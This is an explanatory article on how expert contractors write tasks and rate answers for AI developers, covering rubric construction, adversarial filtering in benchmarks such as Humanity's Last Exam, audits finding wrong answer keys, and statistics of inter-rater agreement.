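# What expert annotation and rating work shows about AI capability in specialised fields

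## What do expert contractors do for AI developers?

Expert annotation is paid work in which specialists write tasks for an AI model or judge its answers. The models are mostly large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and then produce text. Developers can test automatically whether code runs or a sum is right, but no such test exists for a legal memo or an argument about free will, so they pay lawyers and philosophers to write the questions and judge the answers.

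An expert contractor is a specialist paid to do this work, usually through an intermediary firm. Mercor, a San Francisco start-up, is one of the larger intermediaries. It places tens of thousands of professionals in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). A Mercor spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, four in five of them in the United States. A rater is anyone who scores or compares answers, with or without special knowledge of the subject.

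People cite this work as evidence of what AI models can do. The evidence may be a published test with thousands of graded answers, or a contractor's remark that the models have become hard to catch in a mistake. How much weight either deserves depends on seemingly minor details, such as who picked the tasks and how long the rater had.

### One task, from brief to record

Developers rarely publish how a task moves through this system. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes the process for a test of 80 tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, which researchers at the chip maker Nvidia put together through an outside vendor.

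The vendor recruited first. For finance it generally wanted two years at a large bank, for physics and chemistry a PhD from a highly ranked university, and it interviewed candidates about their past projects or their field. Candidates then sat a test on their subject and on the annotation work itself. (Mercor's version, as Fortune describes it, is an application, an interview that an AI system conducts, and a review by staff.)

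The brief called for a task that the specialist might give a junior colleague, that would produce a report of several pages, and that would challenge the best models of July 2025. One finance specialist asked for an investment memo on how an international vaccine fund had raised money on the capital markets. The task's writer could use only public documents, had to explain where the idea came from, and could not use a language model at any stage.

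The writer then drew up a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the answers. Each task had between 15 and 59 criteria, each with a justification and a grade of importance. A more experienced reviewer read everything and had to approve each stage before the writer moved on, sometimes after several rounds. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some point. Wang and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of high standards, but it also means that one specialist's first draft of what a good answer must contain often fails to satisfy another.

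The vendor waited until then to run the task through three models (OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1). The specialist marked every criterion Yes or No for each answer, with a short reason. Each task took 10 to 20 hours in total. The delivered record consists of 7,347 of these Yes/No marks, made by the 38 specialists who took part.

Other projects organise review differently. For *LexRubric* (2026), a test of open-ended legal answers, every item went through three rounds of annotation, each by a different lawyer, at $44.10 to $73.50 per lawyer per item. The total for 872 items was about $154,000. For *ICBCBench* (2026), a test of financial research reports, experts drafted the rubrics, the organisers used GPT-5.4 to refine the structure and wording, and at least three other experts reviewed the result. Wang and colleagues forbade that kind of AI help. Commercial projects also use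 reviewers. OpenTrain AI (2026) advertised for a philosophy lead, at $65 an hour, to check the work of both the trainers and their reviewers.

### The kinds of work

The oldest format is a question with an answer key, which is the answer its writer recorded as correct. A chemist working for Wang and colleagues asked how much sodium hydroxide solution would bring a certain mixture of two weak acids to pH 7, and recorded 0.11938 litres, give or take 0.001. The writer also has to choose that margin, which determines how far an answer can be from the recorded number and still count as correct.

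In a model-breaking task, the contractor gets credit only if a given model fails. The Information spoke to a linguist whose job was to come up with linguistics problems that OpenAI's o3, and later GPT-5, could not solve.

In pairwise comparison, contractors decide which of two answers to the same task is better, or whether they tie. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker in India on Scale AI's annotation platform, Outlier, describes the job as analysing, validating and comparing two answers. A win shows which answer was better, but not whether either was good.

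Scoring on a scale keeps that information. ICBCBench scores each financial report out of 100 points, divided among four to six broad dimensions and a dozen or more narrower ones. Experts built the scale, and an AI model applies it in place of a human grader.

Rubrics break the judgement into even smaller pieces. *PRBench* (2025) groups its criteria for legal answers under headings such as legal accuracy (is the statement of law applicable, correct and complete?) and application of law to the facts (what does the law require or permit here?). In LexRubric, lawyers give each criterion between −10 and 10 points, and some criteria describe things an answer should avoid. The number of criteria varies a lot between tasks. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a legal question about the right form for a contested proxy statement has two criteria, while one about objections to an opponent's document requests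 has 24.

Contractors also mark errors within a model's answers, which is much of the work philosophers are hired to do. Invisible Agency's job advertisement *Philosophy Specialist* offers $8 to $65 an hour for discussing theoretical questions with a model, checking its facts and logic, and recording errors so that others can reproduce them. JT AI Labs offers €20 to €150 for similar work and requires no experience with AI.

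For example, such a contractor might ask whether determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, rules out moral responsibility. The model's response is that in a deterministic world nobody could have acted otherwise, so nobody is responsible. The contractor marks the word "so" because the conclusion needs a further premise, that responsibility requires the ability to act otherwise, which many philosophers reject. The contractor saves the exact question, the answer and the location of the gap, then repeats the question in fresh conversations to see whether the error occurs every time or only occasionally.

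### Training a model and measuring one

A developer can use the same piece of expert work to train a model or to test one. In training, a model can learn to imitate answers that experts wrote, or the developer can use experts' ratings to reward some kinds of answer over others. For example, Palazzolo reports in *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?* that OpenAI, while improving its reasoning models, had scores of biology PhDs summarise the laboratory methods available before August 2024 for measuring the effects of many variants on gene expression. To test a model, the developer can give it a fixed set of tasks and count how many it gets right.

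Testing a model and training it can look the same to a contractor. Fortune reports that Mercor's contractors grade a model's financial memos and legal briefs against detailed rubrics, as an examiner would, so that the system can learn how people make decisions. In an advertisement for a humanities *AI Tutor*, xAI seeks tasks and rubrics that "test and strengthen" its Grok model. Using the same task for both purposes spoils the test, because a model's answer to a question it has practised on no longer shows how it would handle a new one.

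Training work is poor evidence of what a model can do, partly because the tasks keep changing. Developers gain most from examples of what the model still does badly, so contractors move on to new material as it improves, and a failure rate from March describes different tasks from one in September. The guidelines also change, which can change the scores even when the model stays the same. One AI fact checker in Florida complained of three or four revisions to the instructions "back to back". The results also go to the client, who usually has no reason to publish them.

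In ProfBench, Wang and colleagues tested more than 40 named models on one fixed set of tasks. They published half the tasks and held back the other half so that developers could not train on them. They reported that the best model of late 2025 scored 65.9%, and readers could at least find out what that percentage measured.

### What contractors can see, and what they may tell

Some contractors know which model they are working on. The linguist who spoke to The Information could name o3 and GPT-5. Others know only the product. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California, told Nieman Lab that in her Outlier work she mostly reviews real, anonymised chats from products like Meta AI or ChatGPT, in 30-minute blocks, and rates the replies with a rubric. A company can replace the model behind ChatGPT and keep the product name, so a rater who notices an improvement may be unable to say what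 improved.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is the best source on what else raters know, and its detail is hard to find elsewhere. AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. The union and its allies recruited people through worker networks and social media, so workers with complaints were probably more likely to respond. The median wage in the sample was $15 an hour, which puts most of the sample well below the specialist tier.

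Some of these workers learned that a reviewer had rejected their work but never learned why. One former Outlier contractor, a business specialist, had answers marked down by someone without that background and had to appeal. The contractor said managers preferred that people raise their average by doing more tasks. Only 14% of respondents called the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. The lack of feedback matters for the ratings too, because a rater who never learns that colleagues scored the same answer differently cannot tell a flaw in the model from a quirk of their own.

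The contractors knew less about the data itself. A contractor for the staffing firm Digitive said "no one gave me straight answers" about which metrics the firm collected on their work or why.

Confidentiality agreements limit what contractors can disclose. AWU-CWA and TechEquity call these agreements widespread, and another Digitive worker explained that they keep workers from describing their projects in detail on a CV. Firms seldom publish the terms, so it is hard to say what each agreement forbids. A contractor can often say in general terms that the models have got better or worse, but cannot show the prompts, answers and guidelines that would let anybody check. Most of the interviewees also asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. Fortune (2025) reported a complaint that accused GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, of restricting workers' talk about pay and conditions.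 A team lead among those raters said the firm introduced a new policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey. These allegations concern pay and conditions, not model quality, but raters who feel watched for discussing their wages seem unlikely to discuss their doubts about the guidelines in public.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same answer give the same result. Validity is how far a score measures the ability that people take it to measure. (Philosophers call an argument valid when its conclusion follows from its premises. That is a separate use of the word.)

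A rating can be perfectly reliable but measure little of the expertise a task calls for. One ProfBench task, on whether a tutoring company should enter Hong Kong, includes the criterion that a certain part of the answer stay within 100 words. Raters will agree on whether an answer meets this criterion because they only have to count words. Their ratings show whether the answer followed that instruction, but almost nothing about consulting skill.

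The chemistry question is a subtler case. Its criterion accepts any volume from 0.11838 to 0.12038 litres. Neutralising both acids completely takes 0.06 moles of base, or 0.120 litres at the stated concentration, which is within that range. A model that makes the beginner's mistake of thinking "neutralised" means "pH 7" therefore gets the mark from every rater who applies the criterion properly. This criterion can't catch the confusion on its own, but another in the same task should, because it requires a pH of about 9.05 at the point of full neutralisation.

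High agreement between raters doesn't show that their criteria are valid. Wang and colleagues had two further specialists re-mark 1,127 pairs of answer and criterion and found near-perfect agreement (0.912 on a statistic for which 1 is complete agreement). The raters could clearly apply the criteria consistently, but the reviewers evidently had doubts about whether the criteria were right, since they sent back two in five of them.

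### Time limits, pay and instructions

Google's contracted raters often have a set time for each task. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 69% of respondents, across all employers, had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One Digitive contractor on Google projects checks facts all day, with five minutes per task. A rater at Telus, another of Google's suppliers, described having five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even though the video might last three hours. Telus pays for five minutes of work on such a task even if the rater takes ten.

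This kind of time pressure can reduce the validity of ratings without reducing their reliability. Two raters who both skim the opening of a three-hour video may well agree with each other, so a manager who checks only agreement would miss the problem.

Raters' expertise does not always match the work they are given. Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised material they lacked the knowledge to judge, but in late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A score on a specialised answer may then reflect only the parts a non-specialist could understand. A worker with a PhD also said that the company had recruited experts in particular areas of biology but, apart from one task, had given them the same work as everyone else. A dataset rated by PhDs may therefore have made little use of their specialist knowledge.

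Not every expert project has these conditions. At the $14 an hour that Telus raters reported, a five-minute task earns about $1.17, while LexRubric paid a lawyer at least $44 for a single item and ProfBench's specialists had days to do their work. Better-paid work also has problems. Longreads describes it as precarious in its introduction to a feature by Josh Dzieza in The Verge on the lawyers, scientists and writers who do it. Dzieza writes of each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics".

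Pay rules can also affect which failures a developer hears about. A former Outlier worker described a project that gave contractors two hours to make a model misbehave. If they hadn't succeeded by then, the task expired and they earned nothing. A contractor with ten minutes left has a strong incentive to submit the first failure they find, however trivial.

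## What does it show when experts struggle to find a question that a model fails?

The linguist who spoke to The Information used to find three or four linguistics tasks a week that o3 couldn't do. With GPT-5, which came out in the summer of 2025, he was down to one or two. The drop may well mean that the model got better, but the number of failures a contractor finds in a week on a model-breaking project depends on several things besides the model.

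### Attempts, failures and acceptances

The number of tasks a contractor delivers equals the number of questions he tries, times the share the model gets wrong, times the share of those failures that the project accepts. The linguist doesn't say how many questions he tried. If he tried 20 a week with each model and the project accepted every failure, o3 would have failed 15–20% of his questions and GPT-5 5–10%, a drop in the failure rate of between a third and three quarters.

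Other assumptions produce the same fall with no change in how often the model fails:

| Situation | Questions tried | Share the model fails | Share of failures accepted | Tasks per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20 | 20% | 100% | 4 |
| GPT-5 is better | 20 | 10% | 100% | 2 |
| The linguist tries fewer questions | 10 | 20% | 100% | 2 |
| The project is pickier | 20 | 20% | 50% | 2 |

A contractor might try fewer questions because harder questions take longer to write, or because a stronger model's mistakes take longer to confirm. The project's acceptance rule might also become stricter, requiring the model to fail several times in a row. If a model gets a question wrong half the time, a rule that requires one failure accepts the question with probability 1/2, and a rule that requires three accepts it with probability 1/8. For such questions, the stricter rule cuts the contractor's yield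 by three quarters even though the model hasn't changed.

Luck also matters over short periods. A contractor who averages 3.5 finds a week, each independent of the others, will have two or fewer in about one week out of three, so a bad fortnight with a new model is very weak evidence about the model's ability. The linguist was presumably describing months of work, over which luck averages out, but he was relying on memory.

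By the time GPT-5 arrived, the linguist had more practice at finding weak spots. That should have helped him write more questions that the model failed, so the numbers may understate the model's improvement. On the other hand, he had probably used up some of his best ideas. His job was also to help teach the model, so OpenAI may have trained later models on his earlier tasks. In that case, GPT-5 could be unusually good at the kind of problem he likes to write.

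To tell these explanations apart, somebody would have to record:

- every question the contractor tried, including the ones the model got right and the ones he abandoned halfway
- the hours he spent, with writing and checking listed separately
- the exact model version, how long it could reason, and whether it could search the web
- how many times he ran each question, with the result of each run
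- the acceptance rule, the date of any change to it, and the failures that a reviewer turned down

The best check is to give GPT-5 the saved questions that the expert wrote to stump o3, and give o3 the ones he wrote to stump GPT-5. The comparison has to include the questions that the models got right. Re-running only o3's failures would make any newer model look better than it is, because some of those failures happened by chance and o3 itself would get a few of them right on a second try.

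### How Humanity's Last Exam used failure as a filter

Adversarial filtering applies the model-breaking rule to building a test. The organisers discard the questions that current models answer correctly and keep the rest. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, organised it with Scale AI, the company behind Outlier. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked.

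Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers paid prizes of $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

Contributors submitted each question with its answer and a worked solution. Each question needed a single answer that experts in the field would accept and that a quick web search would not find. One linguistics question gives the Hebrew text of Psalm 104:7 and asks which syllables end in a consonant sound, according to recent research on a medieval tradition of pronunciation. The organisers refused open-ended questions and told reviewers to give a zero to any question about what is ethical or unethical, which rules out much of philosophy.

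Before anyone reviewed a question, the submission system tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It also tested questions without images on two smaller or earlier versions of o1. GPT-4o graded the answers. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if only one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess.

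The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 of which (19%) stumped the models. The linguist's account lacks a total like this, though even this one is rough, because a contributor who reworded the same question five times may well count as five attempts.

Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* is a contributor's account of writing questions for the exam. The contributor was used to the free versions of the models and found these harder to stump than expected. Often several models missed a question but one got it right, which was enough to disqualify it. The contributor's son suggested asking for hyperfactorials (the hyperfactorial of 3 is 1¹ × 2² × 3³, or 108), and they found some fairly low numbers for which every model answered incorrectly. The human judges rejected the question as too simple.

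Those judges had graduate degrees in their fields. Each question got one to three reviews, mostly to help the writer improve it, and then the organisers and a group of expert reviewers chose the final questions. The Nature version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports that 13,000 submissions were narrowed to 6,000 candidates and then to 2,500 public questions, with others held back as a private set.

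Reviewers did not have to verify a worked solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, which is a short time for a question meant to require a PhD.

### Why the first scores were so low

When HLE launched, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues treat these scores as a sign of how far models were from human experts, but also say the scores are low "partially by design".

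"Partially" seems too weak for the models used in the filter. Suppose o1 solves 90% of the questions in one pool and 10% in another. Once the questions it solved are removed, it scores close to zero on what remains of either pool. A model's first score on questions it was used to filter is therefore almost no evidence of how good the model is.

The scores weren't zero because models don't give the same answer every time. o1 scored 8.0% on questions that, apart from some multiple-choice ones, it had already failed once. The same randomness would raise a new model's score on a contractor's questions that an earlier model had failed.

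A model that wasn't used to filter the questions has an advantage. On the text-only questions, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 13.4% against 7.8% for o1. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in ability, but the filter had removed every short-answer question that o1 solved and kept the ones that only o3-mini could have solved. The advantage didn't help weaker models much, though. Grok 2 wasn't used in the filter either, and it scored 3.0%.

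Later scores mean more, because the questions stay the same while the models change. The Nature version reports 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25.3% for GPT-5. xAI's own figure for Grok 4, announced in July 2025, was 44.4%, probably measured under different settings. In early 2026, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported 40.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 39.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the text-only questions. Newer models have come out since, so the current best is probably higher. The Nature version separately lists models released after the test, because their developers had access to the public questions.

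### How filtering collects wrong answer keys

A filter that keeps the questions models get "wrong" also keeps the questions where the model is right and the answer key is wrong.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key. A model solves 80% of the other 950, and the organisers discard those 760 questions, leaving 190 sound ones. About 50 faulty questions also remain, because a model that gives the true answer to a faulty question doesn't match the key. So about 21% of the remaining 240 questions are faulty, compared with 5% of the original pool.

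With a better model the problem gets worse. If it solves 95% of the sound questions, only 47 or 48 of them survive alongside the 50 faulty ones, and about half the test is wrong. In general, if a share *e* of the pool has wrong keys and the model solves a share *s* of the sound questions, the faulty share after filtering is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)).

This assumes that the model never matches a wrong key, which is a bit too pessimistic. Some wrong keys come from common mistakes, and a model may make the same mistake and be marked correct. If that happens for 10 of the 50 wrong keys, the faulty share in the first example falls from 21% to 17%.

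Wrong answer keys also lower the score a perfect model could expect to reach, to about 79% on a test where 21% of the keys are wrong. If two models score 77% and 78% on such a test, the difference could easily come from one model happening to match more of the wrong keys.

The same mechanism is useful for finding errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models reason about statistics, re-examined every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. In a high-school exam with 25 such questions, it found two wrong answer keys, one of which had the names of three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other questions were difficult, or they depended on an image or on another question in the exam. A question that every model fails is worth checking for errors before anyone concludes that the models are weak, and HLE consists almost entirely of such questions.

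### What the audits found

FutureHouse, a research lab that builds AI tools for science, ran the first widely reported check of HLE. It examined the chemistry and biology questions using both human reviewers and AI analysis. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading based on published research.

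Phan and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper. Before release, they had run two audits of 200 questions each, in which experts from leading US universities reviewed the questions and each question's author could reply. They fixed or removed the kinds of question that caused problems in the first audit, and from the second they estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set. A separate review of the biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%.

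The gap between 18% and 29% depends partly on how disagreements about a question are settled. Phan and colleagues used several reviewers and let the question writers respond to objections. If one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, their own figure for those subjects rises to 25%. They give reasonable grounds for the more lenient rule. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer, and the others had missed it. But the question writers had prizes and a publication at stake, so they weren't neutral.

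They also point out that some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory experience and are hard to check in the literature. Such questions may be a good way to test knowledge that isn't on the internet, but when a model disagrees with the answer key, an outsider may be unable to tell which is right.

Even the lower figure is easy to explain without assuming the experts were careless. If 18% of the surviving questions have bad answer keys, and 19% of attempts survived the filter, then bad keys made up about 3% of everything contributors tried, which is not a bad error rate for an examiner. The estimate is rough because it ignores the later reviews and counts each attempt as a separate question.

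Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, several AI models tried each question eight times, and in-house experts made the decision. Only 668 questions passed without changes. The team revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

The 1,143 include questions where only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, needed fixing. "Uncertain" means that the team couldn't reach a verdict with the expertise it had. The figures therefore don't show that three quarters of HLE is broken. Among questions that failed the first check, the team marked roughly three quarters of the answers in the humanities and social sciences as uncertain. In mathematics the problem was mostly error, with 37% of the answers to such questions wrong.

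The effect on scores was large. The last two columns of this table cover only questions where the team changed the wording or the answer:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |

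These figures also give an estimate of the share of questions the team changed. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 points on the changed questions. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up 9.95/38.04, or 26%, of the text-only test. The same calculation gives 26% for the other two models in the table. This estimate is close to FutureHouse's figure for chemistry and biology, but the two don't measure quite the same thing, because some of the changes only repaired notation or added a missing assumption.

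The corrected scores may be slightly too high, because AI models helped to find the faulty questions and sometimes suggested the repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but this process is more likely to catch an error in the answer key when the models disagree with the key than when they make the same mistake.

FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics from the research institute Epoch AI, has had similar flaws to HLE. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a corrected version that Epoch AI published in June 2026. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of those errors may not have made the recorded answer wrong, so the share of correct solutions that the old version rejected could be lower. Still, 42% is high for a test that people had been citing as a measure of the limits of AI mathematics.

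SWE-bench Verified is a programming test in which a model must fix real problems in software and is graded by automatic checks. People write those checks, so the test can still have the answer-key problem. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. The Decoder covered the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, and Epoch AI discusses it in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

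The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI picked because models failed them. These were 27.6% of the test, so the flaws it found affect at least 16% of the whole. We would expect this concentration from the calculation above. By looking only at problems that models still couldn't solve, OpenAI unintentionally filtered the test down to a set in which most of the failures were suspect. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores rather than lowering them as the flaws do.

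### GPQA and the use of human experts as a filter

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, relied on experts to establish that its questions were hard. The experts reviewed one another's questions and tried to answer them. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, says on the institute's podcast that this showed, for example, that the chemistry questions were really hard for physicists.

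When a model fails a question, the question might be hard, the recorded answer might be wrong, or the model might have an unusual weakness. Having other experts try the question helps separate these explanations. If a second chemist independently reaches the recorded answer to a chemistry question, that answer is probably right. If a capable physicist can't reach it, the question probably requires knowledge of chemistry and not just patience.

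GPQA was expensive to make, but Burnham thinks it was worth it. In his view, models only saturated it (scored so high that the test stopped separating them) in the winter of 2025, about two years after it came out. Some supposedly hard mathematics tests were saturated as soon as o1 appeared. GPQA is now mostly of historical interest as a measure of the best models, but its method of checking questions would still improve a new test.

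### What a falling yield can support

The linguist is probably finding fewer questions that the model fails because the model has improved. On HLE's fixed questions, o1 scored 8.0% and GPT-5 scored 25.3%. A contractor trying fewer questions can't explain that rise, and neither can wrong answer keys, since they lower scores.

This shows only that GPT-5 probably fails less often than o3 on the kind of short, checkable linguistics problems that this linguist writes. The weekly counts don't show how much less often.

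Even if an expert never stumps a model, this is weak evidence that the model rarely fails unless the expert has tried many questions. If a contractor tries 20 questions in a week and the model answers them all correctly, the true failure rate on such questions could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence level). Lowering that limit to 1.5% would take about 200 attempts without a failure.

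Applying this to ordinary work requires a further inference, because a contractor on a model-breaking project looks for the rare questions that a model can't handle, while ordinary users mostly ask about other things. Suppose one in every thousand questions people ask about language is as difficult as the linguist's. If the model's failure rate on those falls from 18% to 8%, its overall failure rate falls by 0.01 percentage points, which no user would notice.

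A model can also become very hard to stump with puzzles and still be unreliable at simpler tasks. The HLE contributor remarks that AI can beat PhDs in their own field on one question and do worse than third-graders on the next. HLE's rules excluded easy questions even when every model failed them, as with the hyperfactorials, so a high score on HLE would not show that a model had stopped making simple mistakes. To test for those mistakes, researchers need tasks chosen because people do them, whether or not any model fails.

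## How far do experts agree when they rate the same answer?

When a task has no answer key, an expert's score isn't much use if another expert would have scored the same answer very differently. To check this, researchers ask two or more experts to rate the same answers without seeing each other's ratings.

### Why 90% agreement can be a weak result

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of answers to which two raters give the same rating. But raters often agree by chance. Suppose two lawyers each mark the same 100 answers pass or fail. Each passes 90, and their verdicts match on 90 answers, so their agreement is 90%. If each had chosen which 90 to pass at random, without reading the answers, they would both pass a given answer 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, for an average agreement of 82%.

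Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often. The lawyers' kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each had passed only half the answers and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

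The low figure reflects a real problem. The two lawyers agreed on passing 85 answers and failing 5, but each also failed 5 that the other passed. So when one lawyer failed an answer, the other agreed only half the time. This matters a lot to a developer who wants to find the bad answers, but much less to one who only wants to know roughly how many pass.

Some researchers think kappa understates agreement in cases like this. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of reviews at a German medical journal, argues that kappa has made peer review look less reliable than it is. One alternative it recommends, by the statistician Kilem Gwet, assumes much less chance agreement when raters give nearly everything the same verdict. For the two lawyers, Gwet's method gives a chance agreement of 18% and a coefficient of 0.88, twice the kappa for the same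 data.

The study also recommends Cicchetti and Feinstein's approach of reporting agreement on each verdict separately. For the lawyers, agreement was 94% on passes and 50% on fails. These percentages are more useful than either coefficient because they show where the disagreement is. At the German journal, reviewers agreed substantially about which papers to accept but not about which to reject.

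### Scales and larger panels

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike. That makes sense for pass or fail, but on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 is a much smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts large gaps more heavily. Researchers usually square the gap, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

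Krippendorff's alpha is also 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and researchers can adapt it to categories or numerical scales. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had pairs of linguistics students decide whether sentences from TED talks expressed an evaluation. They measured agreement with kappa for the pairs and with alpha once they added a senior linguist's labels.

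The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical scores from several raters. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the answers, with the rest coming from the raters and from chance. If the raters agreed on every answer's score, and the scores differed between answers, the ICC would be 1. Weighted kappa, when it weights disagreements by the square of the gap between scores, is usually close to the ICC on the same ratings.

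All of these coefficients fall when the answers are similar in quality, even if the raters are no less careful. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders, scored from 1 to 7. A reviewer's score was on average 0.54 points from the application's mean score at the Foundation Dam, and 1.00 points from it at the Kavli Trust. But Dam's scores distinguished less well between applications, with an ICC for a single reviewer of 0.18 compared with 0.26 at Kavli, because they varied only about half as much.

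The same thing will happen as AI models improve. If nearly every answer is good, raters have few differences in quality to detect, so a lower kappa than last year's doesn't mean they have become less careful.

### The cancer-research case

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) used 24 papers on whether a virus resembling a mouse tumour virus causes breast cancer in people. Three specialists from a group of seven assessed each paper, answering the same multiple-choice questions every time. At least two of the three agreed on 310 of 336 items (92%), but Krippendorff's alpha was low, at 0.34.

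It's easy to score well on "at least two of three agree". With only two options, two of three raters always agree. Some questions asked whether a paper met a criterion for showing that a microbe causes cancer, and had four options (fulfilled, refuted, uncertain or not examined). If three people chose among these at random, at least two would agree 62.5% of the time, and more often if they favoured some options.

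The researchers blame the low alpha on the small panel, in which one different response has a large effect. They replaced alpha with measures of their own, such as the share of matching pairs. Their explanation is only partly convincing, because when one of three experts dissents, two of the three pairs disagree, and it seems right to count that as a lot of disagreement. On at least a quarter of the items, no more than one pair matched.

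Alpha does not show how mild most of the disagreements were. The three experts each gave a different answer on 26 items, which concerned the size of the sample, whether the findings applied to African populations, and five of the criteria for causing cancer. Experts directly contradicted each other on only 4 of the 336 items, for example when one concluded that a paper supported the cancer link and another concluded that the paper refuted it.

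The experts also wrote longer answers, and these overlapped most on why a paper was relevant and least on the strengths and limits of its methods. The researchers read the answers and found that the experts had mostly picked out different points that didn't conflict. A rubric written by a single expert will therefore probably leave out points that other experts would have rewarded.

### Which criteria do experts agree on?

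Three other studies from 2026 report agreement separately for different criteria or skills.

For *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) had three medical professionals rate 59 answers to questions from pregnant women in India, on a scale from 1 (best) to 3. Eighteen answers received ratings from all three experts, 25 from two and 16 from only one, so the study compares the experts in pairs.

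Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied GPT-5.6's replies to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit. Two raters from a university counselling programme scored 60 replies on how much each one comforted the user (Soothe), offered another way of seeing the situation (Reframe), and agreed with the user's account of what happened and who was at fault (Endorse).

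Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, asked two raters from New York University to score how people handled conflict and managed a project in 30-minute conversations with AI teammates. The raters judged people, not AI answers, but reading a long transcript and applying a rubric is much the same job.

| Study | Criterion | Kappa | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
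| Jha and colleagues | Correctness of the advice | 0.45 | 0.34 to 0.70 across pairs of raters |
| | Fit with local language and culture | 0.37 | 0.09 to 0.60 across pairs |
| | Communication | 0.14 | −0.04 to 0.19 across pairs |
| Chi and colleagues | Soothe | 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.90 (95% interval) |
| | Reframe | 0.69 | 0.39 to 0.85 (95% interval) |
| | Endorse | 0.40 | 0.04 to 0.64 (95% interval) |
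| Globerson and colleagues | Conflict resolution and project management | 0.45 to 0.64 | |

The figures are mostly weighted kappas. They are safer to compare within a study than between studies, because studies differ in their rating scales and in their mix of good and bad answers.

"Communication" in the maternal-health study covered readability, flow and tone, and Jha and colleagues attributed the low agreement to the subjectivity of such judgements. Subjectivity can't be the whole explanation, because the counsellors agreed best on Soothe, which is also largely about tone. The difference may come from how the researchers asked the question. Chi and colleagues split Soothe into three behaviours, such as describing the user's feelings as understandable. Raters first decided whether each behaviour was present and then rated its strength from 1 to 4. The Soothe score also averages the three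 behaviours, which evens out some of the errors in each.

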